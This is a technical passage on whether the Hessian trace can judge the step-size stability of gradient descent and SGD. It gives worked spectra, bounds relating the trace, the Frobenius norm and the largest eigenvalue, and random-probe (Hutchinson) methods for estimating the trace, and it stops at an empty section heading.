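# The Hessian trace as a proxy for local stability of gradient descent and SGD

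## What it means for a step size to be stable

Gradient descent is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. A network has adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training data at given parameter values. At each step gradient descent computes the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss in every parameter, and moves the parameters the opposite way. With θ for the parameters and L for the loss, one update is

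θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where η is the step size, or learning rate. Too small an η wastes computation. Too large an η overshoots the bottom of the valley, and if each overshoot is bigger than the last, training moves away from the minimum it was approaching.

The largest stable step size depends on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian, H, describes this curvature. It is the square matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per parameter. Its trace, tr(H), is the sum of its diagonal entries. Researchers often use the trace to judge whether a step size is safe, although the exact limit for gradient descent depends on the largest eigenvalue of H.

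### Gradient descent in a two-parameter bowl

The loss L(x, y) = 1.5x² + xy + 1.5y² is a bowl with its lowest point at (0, 0). Its Hessian is the same everywhere, with 3s on the diagonal and 1s off it, so the trace is 6. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. This Hessian has eigenvalue 4 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 2 along (1, −1). A Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along its eigenvectors, so this bowl curves twice as sharply along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). The eigenvalues add up to the trace, as they do for any Hessian.

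The gradient here is exactly H times the position, so each update multiplies the error (the displacement from the minimum) by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the error is multiplied by 1 − ηλ. *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* (Beneventano, 2026) describes three cases. If η is below 2/λ, the factor lies between −1 and 1 and the error shrinks exponentially. If η equals 2/λ, the factor is −1 and the iterate jumps back and forth between two points forever. If η is above 2/λ, the error changes sign at every step and grows. Gradient descent converges when the error shrinks along every eigenvector, which happens when η < 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. This report follows common usage and calls λmax the sharpness.

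In the example the limit is 2/4 = 0.5. Starting from (1, 0), at distance 1 from the minimum, gradient descent gives:

| Step size η | Factor along (1, 1) | Factor along (1, −1) | Distance after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.00007 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 | 20 |

Even at η = 0.6 the error along (1, −1) dies away quickly. The sharpest direction alone wrecks the run.

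We can approximate a non-quadratic loss near a minimum θ* by its second-order Taylor expansion, which is quadratic, and apply the same calculation with H evaluated at θ*. The update is called linearly stable if it is stable on this approximation. From here on, "stable" means linearly stable.

A zero eigenvalue multiplies the error in its direction by exactly 1 at each step, so the error neither grows nor shrinks. Networks with more parameters than constraints from the data always have such flat directions, because their minima form a continuous surface along which the loss doesn't change. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) proves the stability limit for this case. If λmax is below 2/η, then for any neighborhood of θ*, however small, the starting points that lead gradient descent to a minimum inside it have positive volume. If λmax is above 2/η, the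 starting points from which gradient descent stays near θ* and converges to a minimum there have zero volume.

No positive step size is stable along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, because the factor is then 1 + η|λ|, which exceeds 1. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* that reducing η only slows the escape. A true minimum has no negative eigenvalues, so the problem arises for Hessians measured partway through training.

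Training with an unstable step size does not always diverge. In a network, the quadratic approximation fails once the error is large enough, and the parameters may move to a flatter region. A fixed step size therefore limits how sharp the minima that training reaches can be. Wu, Ma and E introduced this dynamical-stability view in 2018 in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* and checked it on two small image classifiers, each trained on 1,000 images with squared-error loss. At η = 0.1, where the limit on sharpness is 20, gradient descent ended at an average sharpness of 19.6 on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and 19.8 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). At η = 0.5, where the limit is 4, the averages were 3.9 and 3.6.

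This sharpness is closer to the limit than the theory requires, since any flatter minimum would also have been stable. Later work named this tendency to train near the limit the edge of stability. The 2018 data already include an exception. At η = 0.01 the limit is 200, but the FashionMNIST network stopped at 53.5. The limit is therefore an upper bound on sharpness, but it predicts the actual value poorly when the step size is very small.

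### Random mini-batches

Full-batch gradient descent uses the gradient of the loss over the whole training set at each step, which takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient on a mini-batch, a few training examples drawn at random for each step.

Wu and colleagues found that a minimum can be stable for gradient descent but unstable for SGD. They trained a network to near-zero loss with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.1, on FashionMNIST images plus 200 with random labels. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the minimum was 19.9, just below the stability limit of 2/η = 20. When they switched to SGD at the same step size, it left the minimum with mini-batches of one or four images but stayed with mini-batches of 100. The full-batch Hessian was the same in every case, so its largest eigenvalue cannot explain the difference.

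The explanation starts from the fact that the training loss is an average over examples. Each example i has its own per-sample Hessian H_i, and H is the average of them. Suppose θ* is an interpolating minimum, one at which the model fits every training example exactly. Then every per-sample gradient is zero there, and no mini-batch can move the parameters off θ*. Near θ*, the gradient of a mini-batch is approximately H_B times the error, where H_B is the average of the H_i in that mini-batch. Writing δ for the error, the linearised update is

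δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH_B) δₜ

with a fresh random H_B at each step. Gradient descent multiplies the error by one matrix over and over, whereas SGD multiplies it by a random sequence of matrices.

At a minimum that does not interpolate, the per-sample gradients are zero only on average, so each update also includes noise that does not vanish near θ*. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, showed that this noise does not change the stability threshold, provided no H_i has a negative eigenvalue. Below the threshold, SGD fluctuates at some typical distance from the minimum in the curved directions but may drift without bound in the flat ones.

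### Three meanings of "stable" for SGD

For a random process such as SGD, stability has to be defined by some summary of the error, and the choice of summary can change whether a step size counts as stable. Suppose a model has one parameter and two training examples, whose losses have curvatures 1 and 3 and are both lowest at zero. SGD picks one of the two examples at random at each step. The average curvature is 2, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 1. At η = 0.9, each SGD step multiplies the error by 0.1 or −1.7, with equal probability.

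Stability of the mean is about the error averaged over all possible runs. SGD chooses its mini-batch independently of where the parameters currently are, and H_B averages to H, so

E[δₜ₊₁] = (I − ηH) E[δₜ].

This is the recursion for gradient descent. It follows that the mean stays bounded exactly when η ≤ 2/λmax, which Mulayoff and Michaeli state as a theorem. In the example, each step multiplies the mean by −0.8, so it shrinks and alternates in sign.

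The mean is a weak thing to ask for, since large errors to the left and to the right cancel. Mean-square stability requires the expected squared distance from the minimum to stay bounded, which rules out the cancellation. For one parameter and one example per step, Wu and colleagues worked out the factor by which the expected squared error changes:

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²

Here a is the average curvature and s is the standard deviation of the curvature across examples. The first term is what gradient descent would give. The second comes entirely from the variation in curvature across examples, and it can never reduce the sum. With a = 2, s = 1 and η = 0.9, the sum is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45, so the expected squared error grows by 45% per step even though the mean converges. In this example, the expected squared error shrinks only if η is below 0.8.

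The same ordering holds with any number of parameters. The expected squared error equals the squared length of the mean error plus the variance of the error, so it cannot stay bounded unless the mean error does. The 2/λmax limit for gradient descent therefore also applies to SGD, and any further restriction on SGD's step size comes from the variance.

The weakest condition on fluctuations is stability in probability, which requires that, for any fixed distance, the probability of being further than that from the minimum goes to zero. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* and prove that, with one parameter and curvature h for the sampled example, the condition holds exactly when the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. At η = 0.9, a run that draws the two examples equally often multiplies its error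 by 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17 every two steps, so it converges quickly. This example is stable in probability up to η = 4/3, which is beyond the step size at which the mean starts to diverge.

The typical run can converge while the expected squared error grows, because rare runs can dominate the expectation. After 20 steps, the median error has shrunk to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times its starting size, but the expected squared error has grown nearly 1,700-fold. About 93% of that expected squared error comes from the one run in a million that draws the sharper example 20 times in a row.

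For the linearised system, this evidence makes a serious case for dismissing mean-square instability as an artefact of averaging squared errors. With many parameters, stability in probability is determined by the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which the logarithm of the error grows. Chemnitz and Engel (2025) proved in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* that the sign of this exponent determines whether SGD can accumulate at a given global minimum. It is the right criterion for whether a minimum is reachable at all.

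The usual question about a step size is whether training will stay near the minimum. A real loss is quadratic only in some neighbourhood of the minimum, and training that leaves that neighbourhood may not return. Moderate excursions are not rare, since in any five steps SGD has a 1 in 32 chance of drawing the sharper example every time, which multiplies the error by 14. Experiments on small networks also favour the mean-square criterion. Mulayoff and Michaeli found that it correctly predicted the SGD threshold on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits.

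Mean-square stability is also more practical because the step sizes that satisfy it form a single interval starting at zero and can be described by one upper limit, whereas those stable in probability can fall into several separate intervals. For SGD, "stable" without qualification means mean-square stable from here on.

### Where negative curvature comes from

The trace is a sum of eigenvalues, so it can stand in for the largest one only if negative eigenvalues are not cancelling positive ones. Whether they can depends on a standard split of the Hessian. For squared loss (with the usual factor of ½) and a model with a single output f, Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write it as

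H = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ rᵢ∇²f(xᵢ)

where n is the number of training examples, gᵢ is the gradient of the model's output on example i, and rᵢ is the residual, the output minus the target. The first sum is the Gauss–Newton matrix, G. It is built from squares, so it has no negative eigenvalues. Any negative curvature has to come from the second sum, the residual term.

The residual term vanishes at an interpolating minimum, where every residual is zero, so H = G there. It also vanishes for a model that is linear in its parameters, because ∇²f is then zero, and it can cancel on average if the residuals are unrelated to the model's second derivatives. None of these conditions can be assumed early in training. For other losses, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces the residual, and the first condition becomes that this derivative is zero.

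G alone can describe training quite well, at least late in training. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a language model with 150 million parameters, then replaced its loss at saved checkpoints with a quadratic whose curvature was G. They measured how long the decrease in the quadratic loss stayed within 10% of the decrease in the real loss. At their largest batch size, the quadratic started 90% of the way through training stayed within that margin until the end. The one started halfway through did so for 1.9% of the training budget, and the one started at the first checkpoint for 0.3%. Conclusions from a local quadratic therefore deserve less trust early in a run.

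### The case for the trace

If no eigenvalue of the Hessian H is negative, its trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, λmax. A step size η that satisfies η·tr(H) ≤ 2 then also satisfies ηλmax ≤ 2. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the trace for a two-layer linear network and calls it "a good metric of the local stability of the GD and SGD algorithm" because it bounds λmax from above.

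The two worked examples above challenge that sentence in opposite ways. In the bowl, gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.4, even though η·tr(H) = 2.4 fails the trace condition. The trace there is only 1.5 times λmax, and the example leaves open how tight the bound is for a network with millions of eigenvalues.

With one parameter, the Hessian has a single eigenvalue, so its trace equals λmax and the bound is exact. In the second example, η = 0.9 gives η·tr(H) = 1.8, which satisfies the condition, but the expected squared error of SGD still grows by 45% per step. Even an exact bound on λmax therefore does not guarantee that this error shrinks.

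## Turning a trace into a verdict for gradient descent

The trace helps us judge the stability of full-batch gradient descent only as far as it narrows down λmax, which depends on how many eigenvalues the trace is spread across. We assume for now that H has no negative eigenvalues, as at a true minimum.

### The range of λmax for a given trace

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖H‖F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a symmetric matrix such as a Hessian, it also equals the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Writing λᵢ for the eigenvalues,

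λmax² ≤ Σ λᵢ² ≤ (Σ λᵢ)²

The left inequality holds because λmax² is one term of the sum and no other term is negative. For the right one, expanding the square gives Σ λᵢ² plus products of pairs of eigenvalues, and none of these products is negative. Taking square roots gives

λmax ≤ ‖H‖F ≤ tr(H).

A bound in the other direction uses the rank r, the number of non-zero eigenvalues. The trace is a sum of r numbers that are each at most λmax, so tr(H) ≤ r·λmax. Multiplying both bounds by η and comparing with the limit ηλmax = 2 divides step sizes into three zones:

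- If η·tr(H) is below 2, gradient descent is stable.
- If η·tr(H) is above 2r, it is unstable.
- Between 2 and 2r, the trace does not settle the matter.

The trace and rank alone are not enough to narrow the undecided zone any further. A Hessian with r equal eigenvalues has λmax = tr(H)/r, while one with the same trace but a single large eigenvalue and r − 1 tiny ones has λmax almost equal to tr(H). Any step size strictly inside the zone is stable for the first Hessian and unstable for the second if its largest eigenvalue is close enough to tr(H).

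For neural networks, the range of undecided step sizes is very wide. At an interpolating minimum, H equals the Gauss–Newton matrix G. Arjevani (2026) points out in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that each training example adds a matrix of rank at most one to G when the model has a single output. The rank of G therefore cannot exceed the number of examples. With several outputs, the limit is the number of examples times the number of outputs. For a ten-class classifier with 50,000 training images, G could have a rank of 500,000, and the undecided step sizes would then span a factor of 500,000. In practice, gradient descent is stable if the trace condition holds, but almost nothing can be concluded if the condition fails.

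The effective rank, tr(H)/λmax, is the factor by which the trace overstates λmax. It is 1 when one eigenvalue makes up the whole trace, and the number of non-zero eigenvalues when they are all equal. The step size η reaches its stability limit when η·tr(H) = 2 × effective rank, so the trace gives an exact test of stability if the effective rank is known.

Some papers define effective rank differently. *On the Convergence of Zeroth-Order Federated Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024) divides the trace by the operator norm, the largest absolute eigenvalue, which equals λmax when no eigenvalue is negative. *Converge Faster, Talk Less* (2025) divides by a smoothness constant, an upper bound on curvature. If that constant exceeds λmax at the point in question, the result understates the slack.

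### A worked spectrum

For example, a Hessian with ten large eigenvalues (100, 60, 40, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 8 and 5) and 100,000 small ones of 0.01 each has a trace of 313 + 1,000 = 1,313. Gradient descent is stable up to η = 2/100 = 0.02, but the trace condition guarantees stability only up to 2/1,313, or about 0.0015. The trace-based limit is too strict by a factor of 13.13, which is the effective rank, tr(H)/λ_max. A run at η = 0.01 is stable, at half the true limit, but its η·tr(H) is about 13, well above the trace condition's threshold of 2.

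Most of the gap between the trace-based limit and the true limit comes from the small eigenvalues. They make up 76% of the trace, although each of them alone would allow a step size of 200. Doubling their number would lower the trace-based limit to 0.0009 but leave the true limit at 0.02.

Squaring the eigenvalues almost removes this problem. The small eigenvalues contribute only 10 to the sum of squares, which is 17,549. The Frobenius norm is the square root of that sum, about 132.5, and it guarantees stability up to η = 0.0151, three quarters of the true limit.

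The Frobenius norm also helps prove instability. Every non-negative eigenvalue satisfies λᵢ² ≤ λmax·λᵢ, and adding these up gives λmax ≥ ‖H‖F²/tr(H). Here this lower bound is 13.4, so every step size above 0.15 is unstable.

| What is known | Provably stable below | Provably unstable above |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and rank | 0.0015 | 152 |
| Trace and Frobenius norm | 0.0151 | 0.15 |
| λmax | 0.02 | 0.02 |

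The random probes used to estimate the trace, covered in the next section, can also estimate the Frobenius norm. Anyone who uses the trace to judge whether gradient descent is stable should measure both.

### Spectra of real networks

Like the spectra measured in many trained networks, the spectrum in the worked example has a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers well above it. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports this pattern for VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, with roughly one outlier per class. According to *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (Li, Wang and Li, 2022), one eigenvalue is typically much larger than the rest in two-class classification.

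The rank limit explains part of the bulk, since G must have many zero eigenvalues when a network has far more parameters than training examples. It cannot explain all of it, because Arjevani finds that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters. Arjevani attributes the bulk to symmetry. In a slightly modified version of the network, the Hessian's symmetries make large groups of eigenvalues equal, many of them zero, and undoing the modification separates the eigenvalues in each group only a little. The number of outliers grows with the number of classes in classification, and with the number of inputs in a regression problem that Arjevani studies.

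However, the number of outliers does not give the effective rank. An eigenvalue can be much larger than any other and still be a small part of the trace, as the eigenvalue 100 is in the worked spectrum. The trace depends heavily on the sum of the bulk eigenvalues, which is hard to judge from a plot with a tall spike at zero.

*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) instead fits the top 6,000 eigenvalues with a power law, in which the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to k⁻ˢ. A power law has no clean boundary between outliers and bulk, and its effective rank is the sum of k⁻ˢ over all k. If the law held for a million eigenvalues, the effective rank would be about 5 for s = 1.2, 14 for s = 1 and 75 for s = 0.8. Even an excellent fit to the top few thousand eigenvalues therefore leaves the slack quite uncertain.

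Direct measurements of both quantities are more informative. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on web text with AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, both alone and combined with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) or one of two modified versions of SAM. SAM computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill to steer training towards flatter regions. The effective ranks below follow from their measurements at the end of training.

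| Parameters | Training method | tr(H) | λmax | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | AdamW | 4,898 | 10.61 | 462 |
| 23.9 million | SAM | 3,325 | 2.71 | 1,227 |
| 23.9 million | Preconditioned SAM | 3,183 | 5.62 | 566 |
| 23.9 million | Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 2,687 | 6.20 | 433 |
| 117.9 million | AdamW | 3,299 | 9.26 | 356 |
| 117.9 million | SAM | 2,236 | 3.38 | 661 |
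| 117.9 million | Preconditioned SAM | 2,920 | 7.42 | 394 |
| 117.9 million | Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 2,791 | 8.88 | 314 |

For these models the trace condition is between 314 and 1,227 times too strict. In the first row it allows a step size of 0.0004, compared with 0.19 from λmax. (Both figures are for plain gradient descent started from the final weights. AdamW has a different limit.)

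The measurements also suggest that a low effective rank taken from the fine-tuning literature could easily be wrong for a model trained from scratch. *On the Convergence of Zeroth-Order Federated Tuning for Large Language Models* assumes that the effective rank is small, citing evidence that fine-tuning can take place in a subspace of at most 200 dimensions. All eight models in the table have effective ranks above 200, but they were still learning language from scratch, so they do not refute the assumption for fine-tuning.

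### Negative eigenvalues

A Hessian with eigenvalues 3 and −4 has trace −1, which is not an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, 3. Because the trace is negative, every positive step size satisfies η·tr(H) ≤ 2. The proof above fails here because the product of 3 and −4 is negative.

Unlike a negative trace, a small positive trace gives no warning of instability, and it can result from negative eigenvalues that look negligible. Adding 130,000 eigenvalues of −0.01 to the worked spectrum lowers the trace from 1,313 to 13. The trace condition then allows step sizes up to 0.15, but at η = 0.1 each step multiplies the error along the sharpest direction by −9. The negative eigenvalues mean that no step size is strictly stable for this Hessian, but the error along their directions grows by only 0.1% per step. The dangerous growth comes from λmax, which the trace no longer bounds.

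The Hessians of trained networks do have negative eigenvalues. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* found them in VGG11 after hundreds of epochs with a carefully tuned step size. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found negative eigenvalues of very large magnitude in an OpenAI language model with about 120 billion parameters. Their result only suggests what the Hessian of the training loss looks like, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data and they computed the Hessian on different text.

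When H has negative eigenvalues, two of the earlier inequalities still hold, but the sharper proof of instability from ‖H‖F²/tr(H) fails. The Frobenius norm is still an upper bound on λmax, because λmax² is still one of the terms in ‖H‖F². In the modified spectrum, the norm rises only from 132.47 to 132.52. The proof of instability from the trace and rank also still works, since negative eigenvalues only lower the trace.

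Adding the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues to the trace repairs the bound. If N is the sum of those absolute values, tr(H) + N is the sum of the positive eigenvalues, which is at least λmax. For eigenvalues 3 and −4, this gives −1 + 4 = 3. *Converge Faster, Talk Less* suggests summing the absolute values of all the eigenvalues, which equals tr(H) + 2N and gives 7 in this example. Both methods require knowing N. A numerical method that recovers all the negative eigenvalues will usually find λmax too, so this repair is mainly useful in theoretical work, where the model's structure may give an upper bound on N.

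A cruder repair needs only the most negative eigenvalue. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) shifts every eigenvalue up by its absolute value, so that none is negative, in order to estimate a related trace. For a Hessian with D eigenvalues, the same shift gives

λmax ≤ tr(H) + (D − 1)|λmin|

where λmin is the most negative eigenvalue. The factor D − 1 makes this hopeless for most networks. A single extra eigenvalue of −1 in the original worked spectrum would raise the bound from 1,313 to about 101,000.

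The more common choice is to replace H with G, which never has negative eigenvalues. The trace of G is therefore an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of G, but that eigenvalue may differ from λmax. Away from an interpolating minimum, a safe bound on λmax is tr(G) plus the largest eigenvalue of the residual term, H − G. Li and colleagues cite evidence that G dominates the residual term in the top eigenvalue, which supports using tr(G) alone as an approximation.

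In seven of the eight language-model cases above, tr(G) was 0.4% to 7% below tr(H). In the eighth, the larger model trained with preconditioned SAM, it was 29% below. The close agreement in the other seven doesn't establish that the residual term is small, because that term could have large positive and negative eigenvalues that cancel in the trace.

### The Wolkowicz–Styan bound

Combining the trace with the Frobenius norm gives a bound that holds whatever the signs of the eigenvalues. Wolkowicz and Styan (1980), in *Bounds for eigenvalues using traces*, gave the version for matrices. Let μ = tr(H)/D be the mean of the D eigenvalues and σ² = ‖H‖F²/D − μ² their variance. Then

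λmax ≤ μ + σ√(D − 1).

The bound follows from the fact that deviations from the mean sum to zero. If λmax exceeds the mean by d, the deviations of the other D − 1 eigenvalues sum to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, in which case it is d²/(D − 1). The sum of all squared deviations, Dσ², is therefore at least d² + d²/(D − 1) = d²D/(D − 1), and solving for d gives the bound.

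Merikoski and Virtanen (2001), in *Best Possible Bounds for Ordered Positive Numbers Using Their Sum and Product*, note that the underlying inequality goes back to Laguerre, Samuelson and others, and that no better bound is possible from the trace and Frobenius norm alone. One of their examples is a six-by-six matrix with trace 0 and largest eigenvalue 8.82. The trace alone gives no upper bound on that eigenvalue, the Frobenius norm gives 12, and the Wolkowicz–Styan bound gives 10.95. For the two-parameter bowl in the previous section, with eigenvalues 4 and 2, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so the bound is 4, which is exactly the largest eigenvalue.

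The bound is never looser than the Frobenius norm, but the improvement shrinks as the number of eigenvalues grows. For the worked spectrum, the bound is 132.42 and the Frobenius norm is 132.47. With a hundred thousand parameters, the mean eigenvalue is too small to tighten the bound noticeably. The remaining slack comes from several outliers of similar size. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the Frobenius norm overstates λmax by a factor of √k, and the trace by a factor of k.

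The bound is attractive for theory because it avoids solving for eigenvalues. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the cross-entropy loss of three-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, penalises a model for giving the correct class a low probability. The paper derives exact formulas for tr(H) and ‖H‖F² in terms of the weights, the hidden layer's outputs and the inner products between training examples. The formulas cover several smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh.

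Omae and colleagues then trained networks with 13 parameters and compared the bound with the numerically computed λmax at 353 critical points, where the gradient is zero. The two were close. Thirteen eigenvalues cannot form much of a bulk, so the experiment checks the formulas well but is weak evidence of how tight the bound is in a large network. The formula for ‖H‖F² also involves every pair of training examples, so computing it takes a lot of work for large datasets. Omae and colleagues sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so for an averaged loss, the bound has to be divided by the number of examples before it is compared with 2/η.

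### Equal traces, different limits

A Hessian with a single non-zero eigenvalue of 1,313 and a Hessian with 1,313 eigenvalues of 1 both have the same trace as the worked spectrum. The step size limit is 0.0015 for the single eigenvalue, 0.02 for the worked spectrum and 2 for the equal eigenvalues.

This difference has a concrete meaning in a diagonal linear network, which is a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of parameters. Wu and Su proved that, at a minimum of such a network, λmax roughly tracks the largest coefficient and the trace roughly tracks the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A solution that relies on one input feature can therefore have about the same trace as one that spreads the same total over a hundred features, but a far lower limit on the step size.

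Ranking networks by trace can even reverse their order by λmax. Because λmax is the trace divided by the effective rank, a network with a larger trace has a smaller λmax if its effective rank is larger by a greater factor. This happened in the smaller language models that Singh and colleagues measured. Among the three trained with versions of SAM, ordinary SAM had the largest trace and preconditioned Functional-SAM the smallest, but the order by λmax was the reverse. The trace for ordinary SAM was 24% larger than for preconditioned Functional-SAM, but its effective rank was 2.8 times as large, so plain gradient descent would be stable at step sizes up to 0.74 at the ordinary SAM solution and only 0.32 at the other.

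The trace was of some use for ranking the networks by λmax. AdamW alone had the largest trace and the largest λmax at both model sizes, and among the larger models, the two rankings differed only in the order of the two preconditioned versions of SAM. But small differences in trace are weak evidence of which network has the larger λmax. A trace ranking is certain to match the λmax ranking only when one network's lower bound on λmax exceeds the other's upper bound, which will rarely happen with effective ranks in the hundreds.

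The trace is also hard to compare across networks of different sizes. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) prefers λmax as a sharpness measure because the trace grows with the number of parameters. In the worked spectrum, the trace does grow if extra parameters only add to the bulk, but in real networks it need not. The larger of the two AdamW models above has five times as many parameters as the smaller, yet its trace is a third lower. It was also trained on more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Dividing the trace by the number of parameters would not make the two models comparable, because it would suggest a sevenfold drop in curvature when λmax is only 13% lower.

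## Measuring the trace of a trained network

The trace is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, but nobody can write out the Hessian of a large network. With 7 billion parameters it has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill about 200 exabytes at four bytes each. The usual method instead estimates the trace by multiplying H by random vectors:

1. Fix the parameters, the training examples and the loss, and switch off anything random in the model.
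2. Draw a probe z, a vector with one random entry, +1 or −1, for each parameter.
3. Compute the product Hz without forming H.
4. Record zᵀHz, the inner product of z and Hz, and ‖Hz‖², the squared length of Hz.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh probes. The average of zᵀHz estimates tr(H), and the average of ‖Hz‖² estimates ‖H‖F², the squared Frobenius norm.
6. Divide the standard deviation of the zᵀHz values by the square root of the number of probes. This is the standard error of the trace.

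### Hessian–vector products

Step 3 is possible because Hz is a gradient. For a fixed z, the inner product of ∇L(θ) and z is a single number that depends on θ, and its gradient with respect to θ is Hz. The automatic differentiation software used for training can therefore compute Hz without storing the matrix H.

*PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an open-source tool for these measurements, states that a Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as one gradient, but timings suggest that it takes more. *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, 2024), a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference, timed an image classifier (ResNet34) and two transformers on one GPU. With the JAX library, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. With PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the transformers,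 although the PyTorch interface used was still at an early stage.

Another method compares gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Approximating a Hessian-vector product by finite differences requires two gradient computations and suits models that are too large for one device. *Why HVP, not full H*, a guide to the software package hessian_eigenthings, explains that PyTorch's standard way of splitting such models across devices prevents the software from differentiating a gradient. Granziol and Juarev used finite differences for this reason. For a language model with 32 billion parameters, one Hessian-vector product on a batch of 64 sequences took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs, so a hundred probes would take about 16 minutes.

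The same routine measures Batch Sharpness when a mini-batch's own gradient replaces z. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) introduced this normalised curvature.

### Hutchinson's estimator

The average of zᵀHz over random probes is known as Hutchinson's estimator, or the Girard–Hutchinson estimator. Writing out the product shows why it works:

zᵀHz = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢzᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

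With random signs, every zᵢ² is 1, so the first sum is exactly tr(H). Each product zᵢzⱼ in the second sum is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so that sum averages to zero. The estimator is therefore unbiased for eigenvalues of any sign. The proof also works for Gaussian probes, whose entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, because zᵢ² then averages to 1. Applying the result to H² shows that ‖Hz‖² = zᵀH²z averages to tr(H²), which is ‖H‖F².

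For a single probe, Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, give these variances:

- Gaussian probes: 2‖H‖F²
- Random signs: 2(‖H‖F² − Σ Hᵢᵢ²)

The Gaussian formula follows from writing zᵀHz as Σ λᵢuᵢ², where uᵢ is the component of z along the i-th eigenvector of H. The uᵢ are again independent standard normal variables, so each uᵢ² has variance 2. Averaging s probes divides both variances by s.

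Random signs are never worse, and they are exact for a diagonal matrix. *Trace estimation*, another hessian_eigenthings guide, lists them as the package's default. But for a matrix with the worked spectrum of the previous section and equal diagonal entries, random signs would reduce the variance by only 0.1%.

### How many probes to use

The spectrum in the worked example has a trace of 1,313 and a sum of squared eigenvalues of 17,549. A trace estimate from one Gaussian probe therefore has a standard deviation of √(2 × 17,549) ≈ 187, or about 14% of the trace. Averaging a hundred probes reduces the error to 1.4%, and each further decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many probes.

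General guarantees require far more probes than this. Suppose we want an error below 10% with 95% probability. A bound that ignores the spectrum, listed in *Accurate Trace Estimation with Fewer Random Bits via Recursive TensorSketch* (2026), requires about 7,400 Gaussian probes. A bound that uses the Frobenius norm and the largest absolute eigenvalue, quoted in *Stochastic trace estimation for positive trace-class operators* (2026), requires 27. Treating the average as normally distributed gives an estimate of about 8. It makes more sense to keep adding probes until the standard error is small enough.

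The number of probes needed depends on the effective rank, tr(H)/λmax. If no eigenvalue is negative, ‖H‖F² is at most λmax·tr(H), so the relative error of one Gaussian probe is at most

√(2 / effective rank).

The error of a single probe is 141% when one eigenvalue makes up the whole trace. It is at most 6.6% for the smaller AdamW language model in the previous section, which has an effective rank of 462. A higher effective rank therefore reduces the number of probes needed to estimate the trace, but it also makes the trace less informative about λmax.

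Negative eigenvalues can make the relative error much worse. In the previous section's modified spectrum, the trace is only 13, but the standard deviation is still 187. After a hundred probes, the standard error is about 19, and the estimated trace has roughly a one in four chance of being negative.

For the worked spectrum, estimating the Frobenius norm takes more probes than estimating the trace. One Gaussian probe estimates ‖H‖F² with an error of 87%, so a hundred probes estimate ‖H‖F to within about 4%, which is accurate enough for the bounds in the previous section.

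### Hutch++ and XTrace

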